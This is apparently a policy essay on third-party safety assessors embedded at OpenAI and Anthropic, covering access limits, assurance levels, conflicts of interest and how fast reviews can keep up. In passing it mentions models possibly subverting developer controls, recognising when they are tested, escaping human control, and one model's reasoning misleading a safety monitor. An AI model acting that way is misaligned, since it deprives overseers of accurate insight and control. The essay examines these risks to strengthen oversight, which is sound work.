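| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | OpenAI controls the use of what its staff say |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and later the monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of selected alignment tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
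| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. The team will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). One is that models have not attempted to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. This is unusually specific for a safety claim, and a single confirmed attempt would refute it. Another, that training did not encourage subversion, is much harder to test.

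Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from an engineer's careless remark, but it could also stop Apollo from publishing facts that only staff know, such as why a team skipped a test. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets the priorities within it, which is important because OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed some failures.

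Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any agreement. For six weeks from early December, the non-profit's staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and review some of OpenAI's tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the equipment. OpenAI must also approve the staff.

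Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results. The public may most need these results, because some of the worst risks may arise first in such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, which is a safeguard if the committee is willing to act on bad news. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans a broader assessment for early 2027.

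Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training and publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessor who helps fix a training run is poorly placed to judge it independently afterwards.

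Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair, though they could still become a step towards fulfilling the pledge.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

METR had investigated OpenAI before. In August, it published its inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face. Stan reported that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models for that inquiry.

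An assessor needs a lot of computing power for such work because, in practice, AI models have to do most of the reading. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million for a closer look. Six people who each read one transcript a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 13 years to read the flagged ones alone.

The credits are not good evidence that OpenAI bought a favourable result. They covered the cost of the work, and METR could not have used them for salaries or rent, whereas a fee paid by an auditee is income for the auditor. The credits were also small next to METR's other funding: $400,000 is about 0.6 per cent of the commitments of about $71 million that METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

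However, METR could apparently have afforded to buy the credits itself, which would have removed an easy criticism. Free credits also give a developer some influence over how much an assessor can examine. If METR used OpenAI's models to analyse the records, those models might have missed the same things as OpenAI's own monitors, whoever paid for the credits. A second analysis with another company's model would help check for this.

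METR depended on OpenAI much more for records than for money. Donor funding can't give an assessor access to transcripts that the developer doesn't want to share.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed their four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026, before these arrangements existed. The levels rank audits by how much the auditor examines and how much the auditor has to assume.

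| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor has to assume | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly a particular system, over some weeks, through a programming interface | That much of the company's information is accurate | The best existing practice and the proposed baseline |
| 2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less, because the auditor relies less on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
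| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Less again, but the company could still be deceiving the auditor | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The same range, with methods that can expose deception | Not the company's honesty, since the auditor can rule out material deception | Not yet feasible |

A deception is material if it is large enough to matter to the audit's conclusions. To rule one out, an auditor would have to know that the company had hidden no relevant model, computer or log. Interviews and documents can't prove that, and a signature from a chip covers only the work done on that chip.

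The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues is hard to place on this scale. They saw confidential information but had no access to a model, and they accepted nearly all the facts without checking them, so their review belongs at or below level 1. METR's eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic came close to level 2, but only on a single question. With its continuing access, METR could reach level 2 more generally if it also examined matters such as information security and Anthropic's safety decisions.

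Apollo's four months at OpenAI may reach the depth of level 2 for one kind of risk. Transluce's pilot is closer to level 1, with some extra access, because it covers selected tests and a few models. Goodfire's work is hard to place because it is not mainly an audit. None of these arrangements reaches level 3, since the developers still decide much of what the assessors see.

Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped to write the scale by which others may judge their work. Even so, the best practice of the time is only at the lowest of the scale's four levels.

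Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. This requirement would suit METR's October conclusion because that conclusion rests mainly on the limits of the models that existed in July.

### Secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to restrict what information assessors take away. Anthropic explains that some information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. METR also works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete directly, and although a company laptop can stop assessors from copying files, they can still remember useful ideas.

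Attackers can also target assessors. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information. A developer could reasonably conclude that assessors should work on its premises and equipment, as OpenAI requires. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the assessor's team.

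In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and tell good assessors from lenient ones. Competitors could also copy safety methods that work. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face inquiry, concedes that even its report withheld the team's prompts and code, so an outsider could follow the reasoning but not repeat the analysis exactly.

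A second assessor with the same access could examine the redacted evidence and publish its own conclusion. This would resemble Gujarat's back-checks. The redacted evidence would stay hidden from the public, though a few more people would see it.

### Consent, capture and speed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Neither the White House accord nor California's SB 813 changes this. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, but a developer can refuse an assessor's request or end the arrangement. The assessor's main recourse is then to say so publicly, which could embarrass a company that has advertised its openness.

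Gyges also doubts METR's independence, and quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR shares a research centre with staff from some of these companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. OpenAI's agreements include rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods, which can limit some of these problems but can't do much about social ties.

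METR's published work is some evidence that the companies it assesses have not captured it. METR called Anthropic's case for ruling out misalignment far from adequate and suggested that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold. But in both reviews METR also agreed that the risk was low, which made the criticism easier for Anthropic to accept. Their relationship will be tested much more severely if METR concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to use.

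Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even good findings may achieve little if they don't influence the developer's decisions. None of the arrangements requires a company to delay a model if an assessor objects.

The assessors may also struggle to keep up. METR published its review of the misalignment claim on 20 October, about 14 weeks after the date the claim applied to. By then, it had already published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, an 11-week assessment now spans as much progress as a five-month assessment used to.

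More access will not solve this if nobody knows how to interpret the evidence. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the available tests. Measurement is harder still when models can tell they are being tested. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that assessors need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

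Assessors can use AI to work faster, but that AI may share the weaknesses of the systems they assess. For example, a model's harmless-sounding reasoning could mislead an assessor's AI, as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.
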